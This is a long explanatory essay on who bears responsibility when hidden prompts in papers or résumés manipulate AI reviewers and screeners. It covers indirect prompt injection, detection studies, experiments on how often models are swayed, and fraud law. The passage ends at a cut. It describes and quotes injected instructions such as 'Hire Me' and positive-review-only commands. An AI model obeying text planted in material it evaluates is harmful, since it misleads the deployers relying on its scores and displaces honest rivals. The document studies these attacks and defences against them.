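# Who is responsible when a hidden prompt manipulates an AI evaluator

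## What happens when a hidden prompt sways an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is an AI system used to score, rank, summarise or make recommendations about submissions such as research papers, job applications, essays or court filings. A hidden prompt is text in a submission that the AI reads but a human reader does not see. Most people who hide one want a better result than the document would otherwise get. If it works, someone else may lose a place, a grade or a job, and it is not obvious who is responsible. The person who hid the text acted on purpose, but it could only work because someone else let an AI do some of the judging, often with a tool that an institution had bought and one or two companies had built.

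The practice came to wide notice in July 2025. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) found one more in a search of the server on 7 July, bringing the total to 18. The journal Nature separately counted 18, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The manuscripts Nature counted had authors from 44 institutions, while Nikkei Asia reported 14 institutions, probably because it counted only lead authors. Most of the papers were in computer science.

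Ten of the 18 manuscripts in Lin's list contained hidden instructions to write only a positive review. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, two contained both, and three contained an outline for the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention. Seven had identical wording, and Lin infers that authors were copying a template from one another. Nature tentatively traced the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hiding "extra guidance" for AI reviewers. The count is a minimum because most conference submissions aren't public and authors can delete the hidden text before posting their papers.

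The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One, an associate professor at the South Korean university KAIST, called the insertion "inappropriate" and planned to withdraw the paper from a major machine learning conference. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Lin rejects this defence because a trap for lazy reviewers would carry a neutral instruction, one that marks the review without helping the author, and all 18 prompts helped the author. Conference organisers have since set neutral traps themselves, known as detection prompts. These have caused some confusion, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a reviewer who at first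 blamed the authors for one. Lin's objection refutes the trap defence, but the Waseda professor was still partly right, because where a conference bans AI reviewing, a hidden prompt works only if a reviewer has also broken the rules.

### How the text reaches the model

Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions reach an AI model through material it processes rather than from its user. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi described the general form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). A month later, according to Lin, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could lead Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce false information. Job applicants soon adopted the idea.

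Résumé screening shows the steps clearly. The employer or its software supplier writes one set of instructions for every résumé, such as to score the candidate from 0 to 100 against the job description. When a résumé arrives, the software extracts the text from the file. In a simple system, this step keeps the characters but not their appearance, so white text on a white page comes out the same as visible text. The software then adds the extracted text to the instructions and sends both to the model as a single prompt. The model generates a score for the recruiter by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next after everything in the prompt.

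The evaluator is vulnerable because it receives its instructions and the text it evaluates in a single prompt. In December 2025, David C explained this for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, using the same example of a recruiter's tool. A conventional database can keep commands and stored data strictly apart, but a language model has no such boundary inside the prompt and simply predicts the next fragment of text. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on one line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. This stopped working in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel.

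In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) formally states a condition for injection. If *I* is the part of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions, some text *t* from the candidate's document must satisfy *t* ⊆ *I*, meaning that the candidate's words are in the same part of the prompt as the instructions. If the software joins the instructions and the résumé without marking where one ends, every résumé meets this condition, though honest applicants don't exploit it.

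Barach proposes marking off the candidate's text and telling the model never to follow instructions inside the markings. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, every hidden prompt changed the outcome without the defences and none did with them. However, the test used a simulated model that looked for instructions only outside the markings, so the markings could hardly fail. David C thinks such markings make an attack harder but language models remain "inherently confusable", so whoever uses them has to manage the remaining risk.

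Hidden text in a résumé can give an AI evaluator instructions or add information for it to assess. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found both kinds among nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Instruction injection tells the model what to conclude; the crudest example was "Hire Me". Data injection adds facts or keywords, such as a list of programming tools, a professional certificate, or the job advertisement's own requirements copied word for word. Data injection was far more common, and it appeared in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models. The researchers suggest it is more common because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education, then match those fields against the job. A hidden skill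 fits into a field, while "Hire Me" fits into none of them and probably gets lost. The researchers did not test whether either kind changed any hiring decision.

The distinction also matters legally. A hidden list of skills is a claim about the applicant that may be true or false, but an order to rank the applicant first is neither, so it is hard to fit under laws against false statements. A visible lie differs from both because the recruiter can read it and ask about it.

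### The parties, and an invented case

The *injector* is the person who puts the hidden prompt in the document. The *delegator* is the person charged with the judgment, such as a reviewer, recruiter or teacher, who hands some or all of it to an AI evaluator. There is usually also a *deployer*, the institution that puts the AI evaluator to use and in whose name the decision is made. The deployer may buy its tool from a *vendor*, which often builds on a model trained by another company, the *developer*. Some cases lack one or more of these. When a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chatbot against a conference's rules, there is no evaluation-tool vendor and the conference has deployed nothing, although the decision still goes out under its name.

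A deceived employer may get a weaker employee, and readers may get a paper that no one properly checked, but rivals are harmed most. Barach cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion let a weaker candidate outrank a stronger one. If that happens in hiring for a single post, another candidate loses the job. Rivals lose out in peer review too. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025), in its account of a Singapore paper among the 17, pointed out that reviews help decide whether a journal publishes a paper and so affect careers. But the loss is spread across many authors, and it would be hard to name the one whom a particular hidden prompt displaced.

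Suppose an employer screens applicants with a tool bought from a vendor, and the tool runs on a developer's model. One applicant hides an instruction in a résumé telling the model to rank that résumé first, and the tool does so. The employer's recruiter accepts the ranking without further checking, and the employer hires the applicant. A better-qualified rival, who would otherwise have got the job, loses $60,000 as a result. The facts of this invented case are simpler than those of a real case, where the rival would struggle to find out that the hidden text existed, let alone prove that it decided who was hired.

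One widely used test, set out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the result. By this test, the causes of the loss include the hidden instruction, the recruiter's acceptance, the employer's choice of tool, the vendor's way of assembling the prompt and the developer's model. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Causation therefore identifies candidates for responsibility but gives very little help in choosing among them.

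The model itself can be responsible only in a causal sense. Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems are not legal persons and cannot be liable. On this view, they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues build on a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, which separates causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. For hidden prompts, it helps to divide responsibility slightly differently, by its consequences for the person found responsible. These may be moral blame, professional discipline, criminal guilt, liability to pay compensation, or a duty to correct the decision. Each has its own conditions, and a party can meet the conditions for one without meeting those for the others.

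Moral blame has the least formal procedure, but its conditions are fairly strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three that most accounts share: the person contributed causally to the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The applicant in the invented case meets all three. Whether the recruiter is to blame depends on the second condition, and what a person could have known can change over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms and lost control of it. Ignorance was arguably an excuse at the time, but it would be a weak one now. Similarly, a recruiter who had never heard of hidden prompts had a better excuse in 2023 than after the publicity of 2025.

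Professional discipline applies only to people who belong to a profession or institution. A university can discipline a researcher for breaking its rules, and a licensing body can discipline a lawyer, whether or not anyone lost money. Under North Dakota Courts' *Scope* (2006), the introductory note to that state's rules of conduct for lawyers, a lawyer who breaks a rule can face the disciplinary process, but the breach should not by itself give anyone a right to sue. It may still be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. The applicant may not belong to any profession, in which case nobody can discipline them for conduct that could get a researcher fired.

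Common law systems such as those of England and the United States generally require two things for criminal guilt, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind: intention, knowledge or recklessness. Carelessly accepting a ranking would not usually be enough. The applicant plainly acted with intent, but it is unclear whether any criminal law forbids hiding a line of text. Criminal guilt also does not always extend to everyone at fault. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The negligent safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures.

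The rival can claim compensation only for a loss. If the tool had ignored the hidden instruction and ranked the rival first, the applicant would be just as much to blame, but there would be no $60,000 to recover. A rival who has suffered a loss still needs a legal basis for claiming it. Contract law is little help, because contractual duties run almost entirely between the parties to the contract, and the rival has no contract with the applicant, the vendor or the developer. To succeed in negligence, the rival must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people), broke it, and thereby caused harm of a kind the duty covers. An employer can also owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, it is responsible for wrongs its staff commit in their work, so if the recruiter's carelessness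 were a legal wrong against the rival, the employer would have to pay even if it had chosen the tool well and trained the recruiter properly.

Someone who is not at fault in any of these ways can still have a duty to correct the result. The clearest example is in scientific publishing. In *Amending the Scientific Record*, the publisher MDPI follows the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, in treating retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors. So an editor who discovers that a hidden prompt got a paper a favourable review has something to correct, even if the journal was careful. Retraction may be the wrong remedy, because it is meant for papers with unreliable findings, and a paper with a hidden prompt may be sound. A fresh review would be better. The employer in the invented case has a harder correction to make if it finds the hidden text a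 month after hiring, because the applicant is already in the job and the rival may have taken a worse one.

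## How common are hidden prompts, and how often do they work?

In the invented case, the employer's liability for negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen the danger. If hidden prompts turn up in every large batch of applications, the employer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. Their success rate also affects the rival's claim for $60,000, because the hidden text caused no loss if the applicant would have come first without it.

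### How many documents contain hidden text

The best count of hidden prompts comes from the 196,682 hireEZ résumés that Zhang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

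The researchers built two detectors that look for differences between what a person sees and what software extracts. The rule-based detector finds text that is tiny or nearly the colour of the page, then has a language model judge whether each passage is attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The image-based detector gives a model pictures of the pages and the extracted text, and has it identify which words are missing from the pictures.

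Both detectors could process 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked samples of these by hand. Hidden prompts appeared in all 100 sampled résumés that both detectors had flagged, in 60 of the 100 that only the rule-based detector had flagged, and in 41 of the 85 that only the image-based detector had flagged. Overall, about 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% for the image-based detector. Decorative text and leftover watermarks caused many of the errors, and the image-based detector sometimes reported visible text as hidden.

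The researchers used the rule-based detector for the full count because it cost about $20 to run on everything, compared with an estimated $2,680 for the other detector. It flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the matching set and 0.91% of the tracking-system set. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, which is doubtful because in the hand-checked comparison the rule-based detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed only 41 hidden prompts that the other detector caught. Its count was therefore slightly too high, unless both detectors missed a lot. The researchers found no hidden prompts in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 3%, which would more than triple the total. About 1% is still the best estimate, though the true figure could be well above it.

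The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the detailed figures also show a recent fall. In the tracking-system résumés, the share with hidden prompts stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching set, it recently fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The estimated number of résumés with hidden prompts in that set kept growing, but only because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity attracted applicants to the trick and that fear of getting caught then deterred some of them.

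Very few of these applicants hid a command for the AI. Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching set and 95.7% in the tracking-system set, which leaves about 140 résumés with a hidden command, or one in 1,400 of those studied. If a job attracts 250 applicants who behave like the average applicant in the study, the chance that at least one résumé contains hidden text is over 90%, but the chance that at least one contains a command is only about 16%.

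General-purpose software for catching prompt injection would not have helped such an employer much. In a test on 10,000 résumés, two well-known detectors each found 7% or less of the hidden prompts, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. A third flagged nearly every résumé, including honest ones. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text worked, and with the rule-based detector it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

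Companies' figures for hidden text in résumés vary widely. The Star (2025) reported that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds it in around 100,000 résumés a year, about 10% of those it scans with AI. The firm's head of AI solutions told The Independent that the share across all its résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". Greenhouse, a hiring software company, put the figure at 1% of applications. Yet 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using hidden text or prompts, Fortune (2025) reported. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts everyone who tried the trick, even in just one of a hundred applications, while scans count individual documents. Some respondents may also have understood the question loosely. The document counts are the better guide to the risk that any one résumé poses.

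There is no comparable rate for research papers, only known cases such as the 18 manuscripts on Lin's list. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes another detection tool, reports hidden prompts in theses, CVs and personal web pages. It also notes that the organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, found some in papers originally accepted for publication. Acceptance alone does not show that the hidden text helped.

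### What hidden prompts do to AI reviewers

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether hidden prompts helped any applicant, because they had no records of who was shortlisted or hired and chose not to test the prompts on working hiring systems. Evidence that hidden prompts work has to come from experiments, most of which concern peer review.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed the papers as submitted and again with a hidden instruction to give only a positive review, with everything else unchanged. The researchers then looked at papers the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, because these had the most room to rise. The table gives results for seven of the models, as ranges across the sample's three conference years.

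| Model | Released | Low-scoring papers whose score rose | Low-scoring papers that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 8–22% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78% | 25–68% |
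| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |

The developer seems to matter more than the release date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the newest model in the table and among the easiest to sway, while the slightly older GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted. Some of the small rises for the resistant models may be chance, since Li and colleagues note that commercial models' results can vary slightly between runs. Most of the 12 models are small, cheap versions, and the newest came out in May 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models on sale at the end of the year.

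The Gemini figures are less dramatic given how lenient the models are. Gemini 3 Flash gave 8 or more to about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers without any hidden text. The hidden instruction lifted 63% of the rest, or about 8% of all the papers. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) found the same leniency in a test of ten models on 1,000 ICLR papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended acceptance for 94% of them with no hidden text and 100% with it, while the human reviewers' scores were favourable only 43% of the time. Many authors who hide a prompt from a lenient AI reviewer probably gain nothing, because it would have praised the paper anyway.

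A model's resistance to hidden prompts also depends on the whole set-up. GPT-5-mini looks fairly safe in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where only 7–8% of its low-scoring papers reached 8. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that a general hidden instruction raised its average score by only about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. But when they hid a demand for a perfect score, the model gave a perfect score in 30% of cases, and in Keuper's test its acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%. These studies differed in their hidden wording and in what they asked the model to do, and Keuper counted any score of 6 or more as acceptance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the research, warns that a reviewer that is robust in one setting may be vulnerable in another. A vendor's assurance that its model "resists" hidden prompts therefore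 means little unless it is based on tests of the vendor's actual product.

A few models in Keuper's test, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1, barely reacted to the hidden prompts. This was a weak defence, because the same models often gave scores the review form did not allow. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate.

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, uploaded 180 medical manuscripts to four chatbots in July and August 2025 and recorded whether each recommended acceptance. They then hid an instruction to recommend the opposite, which flipped the recommendation in 84.4% of the 720 cases. Adding a warning to the reviewer's request to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript lowered this to 76.8%, but the researchers conclude that warnings make no meaningful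 difference.

But those totals mostly describe sabotage, because the chatbots had initially accepted 643 of the 720, so most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which no author wants. Of the 77 initial rejections, 58 (75%) became acceptances with the hidden text alone, and only 31 (40%) did when the researchers also added the warning. The warning worked much better against the kind of manipulation authors attempt, though 77 cases is a small sample. The study also ran each manuscript only once per condition, so some recommendations might have changed if the same test had been repeated.

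A model can also point out hidden text and still be influenced by it. With the warning, DeepSeek-V3 identified the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. Claude Opus 4 identified it in nearly all of them but changed its recommendation in 39%.

Older models generally did worse. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on versions of one urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. Hidden text raised the rate of acceptance recommendations from zero to nearly 100%. It also cut the share of reviews that found every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%, so a human editor reading those reviews would have had less reason to doubt the score. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) still found AI review systems open to this kind of manipulation.

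### What they do to résumé screeners

Researchers have tested résumé screeners less often. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how two models ranked pools of ten synthetic applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding one sentence of praise or instruction to a résumé moved the applicant up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, praise moved the applicant up less than one place, and an instruction about two.

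The researchers also ranked a mix of five applicants with ten years' experience and five with five years'. They conclude that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" overtake a stronger one, but one of their results is much worse than that. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction moved a less experienced applicant up 6.5 places on average. Even if the model normally put the five less experienced applicants in the bottom five places, their average place would be eighth, so an applicant with the instruction must have finished first or second on average.

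The advantage shrank as more applicants hid text in their résumés. In the equally qualified pools, it almost vanished once about 80% had done so. If only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, the trick is still rare enough in actual hiring to be in the range where it works best.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used more realistic material: 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. They tested nine models and counted an attack as successful only if it moved a person into a higher category than the clean profile had received, such as from "potential match" to "strong match". Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The best combination of defences reduced attacks by only 26.3%. Used alone, a written warning to the model reduced them by 10.1% but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5%, which would harm some honest applicants.

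Recruiters tend to disagree with these findings. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports them as saying that the tactic influences neither the software nor the people who use it. They may be right about commands. The experiments gave the model the applicant's text directly, whereas many commercial systems first sort a résumé into fields, and a command doesn't fit any of them. Hidden keywords may be more effective. In 2024 a ManpowerGroup executive guessed that they might explain 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés (Fortune, 2024). Recruiters also can't fully judge the tactic, because they know only about the attempts they catch. The Star reported that ManpowerGroup discovers some hidden prompts only afterwards.

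### From a score to a decision

None of these experiments included a person making the final decision. To change that decision, hidden text has to reach the model and change its output enough to matter, and the changed output has to go uncorrected in any human review.

A hidden prompt can fail to reach the model. Keuper found that software that reads a PDF's underlying text picked up white-on-white writing, while software that reads an image of the page did not. Google's Gemini chat service missed the hidden text in Keuper's PDFs, yet Tomazini and colleagues flipped 98% of Gemini's recommendations with white text in Word files, so whether the same trick works on Gemini may depend on the file type. Teo and colleagues describe one review system that cuts long papers short, so the model never reads anything hidden after the cut.

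In peer review, a manipulated score is only one of several. If one of four reviewers relies on a manipulated AI review and gives an 8 instead of a 5, the paper's average rises by 0.75. That could get a borderline paper accepted but not a poor one, and a senior reviewer still makes the decision. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. That analysis covered AI assistance with no known manipulation, but it suggests that modest changes in one review have modest effects on the outcome.

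Human reviewers have less chance to correct the result in hiring. A recruiter who interviews the top ten candidates may well notice that one of them is weak, but won't discover the candidate whom the hidden text pushed into eleventh place, however carefully they check the shortlist. Human checking therefore protects the employer from a bad hire better than it protects the displaced candidate. It protects neither if the recruiter trusts the ranking without question, a tendency known as automation bias.

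### Proving causation in a single case

A rival who sues has to prove what happened with one résumé, which average success rates can't show. The most direct evidence comes from giving the same evaluator the same document with only the hidden text removed, and seeing whether the result changes. Barach's benchmark does this for synthetic résumés. It counts an attack as successful if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100 over the clean version, if the verdict moves up to the best category, or if the model follows the hidden instruction. Meeting only the last criterion would not be enough for a compensation claim, since the applicant might have come first anyway.

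One rerun is not enough either, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Choi and colleagues repeated each condition 30 times, which is a sensible pattern to follow. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs in which the document passes with the hidden text, and *p*₀ the share in which it passes without it. Assuming the hidden text never turns a pass into a failure, the probability that it made the difference to a document that passed is

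(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Civil courts in common law systems generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so here *p*₁ must be more than twice *p*₀. In Keuper's averages, acceptance by GPT-5-mini rose from 54% to 100%, so the probability that hidden text made the difference to an accepted paper is 46%, just short of the standard. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 6%. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose from zero to nearly 100%, so the hidden text almost certainly made the difference. A rerun of the actual document is better evidence than these averages, because a weak paper may have had almost no chance without the hidden text.

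Removing only the hidden text matters because other things also raise AI scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports one experiment in which rewording abstracts without changing their meaning raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In another, rewriting papers without changing the science raised scores by 0.45 points. If an author both polished a paper with AI and hid a prompt in it, a good review may be due to the polishing.

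In the invented case, showing that the applicant scores lower without the hidden text doesn't prove that the rival would have come first. The rival needs a rerun of the whole ranking. Among 250 applicants, two or three others may also have hidden something, so someone has to decide whether to remove their text too. If the hidden text listed skills that the applicant really has, a rerun can show that the list raised the applicant's rank, but not that the rank was undeserved. The rival also has to show what the recruiter would have done with the corrected ranking. This is easy in the invented case, because the recruiter accepted the top name without checking. A recruiter who had interviewed five people and kept notes might be able to show that the ranking made no difference.

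All of this depends on records, and the useful ones are the original file, the text the software extracted from it, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the output, and a note of what the recruiter saw and did next. The extracted text is especially valuable because it shows whether the hidden words reached the model. The model version matters because, as Li and colleagues warn, providers' updates can change the results of a rerun. If the employer and vendor kept no logs and the developer has withdrawn the model, the rival can only test a different one, and tests of the same hidden sentence on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 would give very different results.

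## Is hiding a prompt fraud?

The rival in the invented case has to prove that the hidden text changed the result. A prosecutor usually doesn't, because in England and the United States trying to get money by deception is fraud even if it fails. But the prosecutor must show a false or misleading claim, which is easier to find in a hidden list of skills than in a hidden instruction to the AI.

Fraud in its fullest form has five elements. Someone makes a false or misleading representation. It is material, meaning important enough to affect the decision. The person makes it dishonestly, hoping to gain by it. The victim relies on it. As a result, someone gains or loses money or other property. Most fraud laws drop one or more of these elements, so whether a hidden prompt counts as fraud can depend heavily on which law applies.

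| Law | Needs a deceived person? | Needs an actual loss? | Covers failed attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation (England, Wales, Northern Ireland) | No | No, but the aim must be a gain or loss of money or property | Yes |
| Wire fraud (US federal law) | No, but the scheme must aim to deceive | No, but the aim must be to obtain money or property | Yes |
| Fraud, section 263 (Germany) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an attempt |
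| Computer fraud, section 263a (Germany) | No | Yes | Yes, as an attempt |
| Civil deceit (England, US) | Yes | Yes | No |

### Does a hidden order make a false claim?

Under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone else a loss. A representation is a claim about fact, law or somebody's state of mind, and it can be express or implied. To count as false, the claim must be untrue or misleading, and whoever makes it must at least be aware that this is possible. The maximum sentence is ten years.

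A false claim about a skill easily fits this definition. An applicant who lists an unearned certificate in hidden text makes the same claim as one who lists it in visible text, and English courts already punish the visible version. Jon Andrewes became chief executive of a hospice in Taunton after applying in 2004 with false qualifications and experience. He pleaded guilty to fraud by false representation and to an older deception offence, and received two years in prison, according to The Weekly Law Reports' *Regina v Andrewes* (2022). Hiding the claim may help to prove dishonesty, because the applicant made sure the recruiter couldn't see it and ask about it.

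Not all data injection is false, though. An applicant who lists real skills in hidden text has made a true statement, which is hard to call fraud. Copying the job advertisement into the résumé is less clear. A person reading it would not take it for a list of the applicant's skills, but software that sorts résumés into fields might. If the applicant expects this and lacks some of the skills, the text is misleading in the sense the Act requires. The résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied don't show how many of the applicants who hid lists of skills really had them.

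A hidden order is harder to prosecute because "rank this candidate first" can't be true or false. The prosecutor has to argue that the applicant implied something false by submitting the document. The Home Office's explanatory notes, *Fraud Act 2006*, give the example of someone who dishonestly pays with a credit card. Handing over the card implies that they have authority to use it, even if they say nothing. Similarly, someone who submits a résumé arguably implies that the recruiter can see everything in it, or at least that nothing in it is meant to interfere with the assessment.

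Hiding something is more than staying silent about it, so it isn't covered by the usual objection that silence isn't a lie. English law doesn't generally oblige people negotiating a contract to volunteer facts that would hurt their chances, but in *Gordon v Selico* (1986) the Court of Appeal held that covering up dry rot in a flat before its sale was a false representation that the flat had none. US law has a parallel in *United States v. Chanu* (2022), where a federal appeals court upheld the wire fraud convictions of two traders who placed orders they meant to cancel. An order to buy, like an instruction to rank someone first, is neither true nor false, yet the court held that the traders had misled the market about their intentions.

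Both cases help the prosecutor, but neither settles the question. The dry rot and the sham orders misled people about what they were buying or selling, whereas a hidden prompt misleads the recruiter about how the ranking was produced, and the applicant may be as good as the visible résumé suggests. The English definition of fraud is still probably wide enough to cover it, since a misleading implication is enough and the applicant knows the recruiter would assume the ranking was fair. A defence lawyer would have much more to argue about than in a case involving an invented certificate.

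Some hidden orders do contain a false claim. An order worded as if it came from the employer misrepresents who wrote it. The Home Office notes treat phishing the same way, placing the fraud in the pretence that an email comes from a bank. Other hidden prompts combine a claim with an order, for example by calling the applicant exceptionally qualified and telling the model to act on that. General praise is usually opinion, but a made-up specific achievement is a false statement of fact.

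Employers can remove most of the doubt by asking applicants to declare on the application form that their file contains no hidden text. An applicant who signs that declaration falsely has told an express lie, whether the hidden text was an order or a list. Submission terms that require authors to disclose hidden text could also make section 3 of the Act apply, which covers dishonestly failing to disclose information that a person has a legal duty to disclose. According to the Home Office notes, that duty can come from a contract, a statute, a trade custom or a relationship of trust. Without such terms, an ordinary job applicant probably has no such duty.

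The prosecutor must also prove dishonesty. The 2006 notes describe a two-stage test, the second stage of which required that defendants realised reasonable people would think their conduct dishonest. English courts have since dropped that stage. A jury now decides what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct by ordinary standards. An author who makes the Waseda professor's argument that hidden prompts only catch "lazy reviewers" could ask a jury to accept that they sincerely believed only rule-breaking reviewers would be affected. It would not be a defence that other researchers in the field see nothing wrong with hiding prompts.

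### Can anyone deceive a machine?

Deceiving someone traditionally means causing them to believe something false. A language model that scores a résumé may not believe anything, so an applicant could argue that a hidden prompt deceives nobody. How well this argument works depends on the country and on how much of the decision a person makes.

Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act largely settles whether a person in England can make a representation to a machine. A person can do so by submitting the representation, or anything that implies it, to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". Before the Act, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought it unclear whether this was possible. In its notes, the Home Office gives the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. It describes the wording as deliberately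 general, because it would be artificial to treat software differently from a postal system that carries a false statement to no particular person. Recruitment software and a reviewer's chatbot both receive and respond to communications, so they easily fit the wording.

But section 2(5) only establishes that a representation can be made to a system. It doesn't make an instruction a representation. The section covers an applicant who hides a false claim to a degree, even if no human ever reads the file. If the hidden text is "rank me first", however, the applicant can still argue that the system received no claim about any fact, so the prosecutor still has to rely on the implied representation.

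The English offence depends on what the defendant did and intended, not on whether anyone was deceived. In the credit card example, the Home Office notes say it makes no difference whether the merchant is fooled. Similarly, an applicant who hides a prompt could still commit the offence if the recruiter spots it, because the recruiter has still received the text.

German law divides the problem between two offences. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the criminal code, requires a person whose mistaken belief leads them to give up property. Lawmakers added computer fraud, under section 263a, for cases where no person forms a belief. It covers anyone who seeks an unlawful financial benefit and damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing. They can do this by tampering with a program's design, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authority, or otherwise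 influencing the processing without authority.

Hidden prompts fit this list better than they fit the English definition. A false skill is incorrect data, and an order to the model looks like unauthorised influence on the processing, so a German prosecutor would not have to find an implied statement in the order. In *Computerbetrug bei Nichtprüfen von Daten durch das Programm* (2024), the LG Nürnberg-Fürth, a regional court in Bavaria, held that feeding incorrect data to a program can be computer fraud even if the program never checks it. The case concerned doctors' false bills submitted through an online portal.

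In Germany, the difficulty is proving a financial loss. Section 263a requires the data processing itself to cause the loss more or less directly, as when software pays out on a false bill. A ranking that a recruiter then considers doesn't cost the employer anything yet. If the recruiter hires the applicant because of the ranking, the prosecutor would turn to section 263, with the recruiter as the deceived person. German courts generally compare the value of the employee's work with the salary, so an employer who hires a competent applicant may have no loss. The courts make exceptions, for instance for posts that require special trust.

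US wire fraud, the federal offence of using electronic communications for a fraudulent scheme, has no equivalent of section 2(5). This rarely matters in hiring, because someone at the employer usually acts on the software's output. In the invented case, the recruiter wrongly thinks that the tool ranked the applicant on merit. If the employer had automated the whole decision, the applicant could argue that they meant to influence software, not deceive anyone. A prosecutor could answer that the employer pays the salary, and the applicant intended it to pay on the basis of a lie. That answer is stronger when the hidden prompt claims a false degree than when it only gives the software an order, because the employer's own criteria would have counted against the applicant if it had known the truth about the degree.

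### Is a job, a grade or a publication property?

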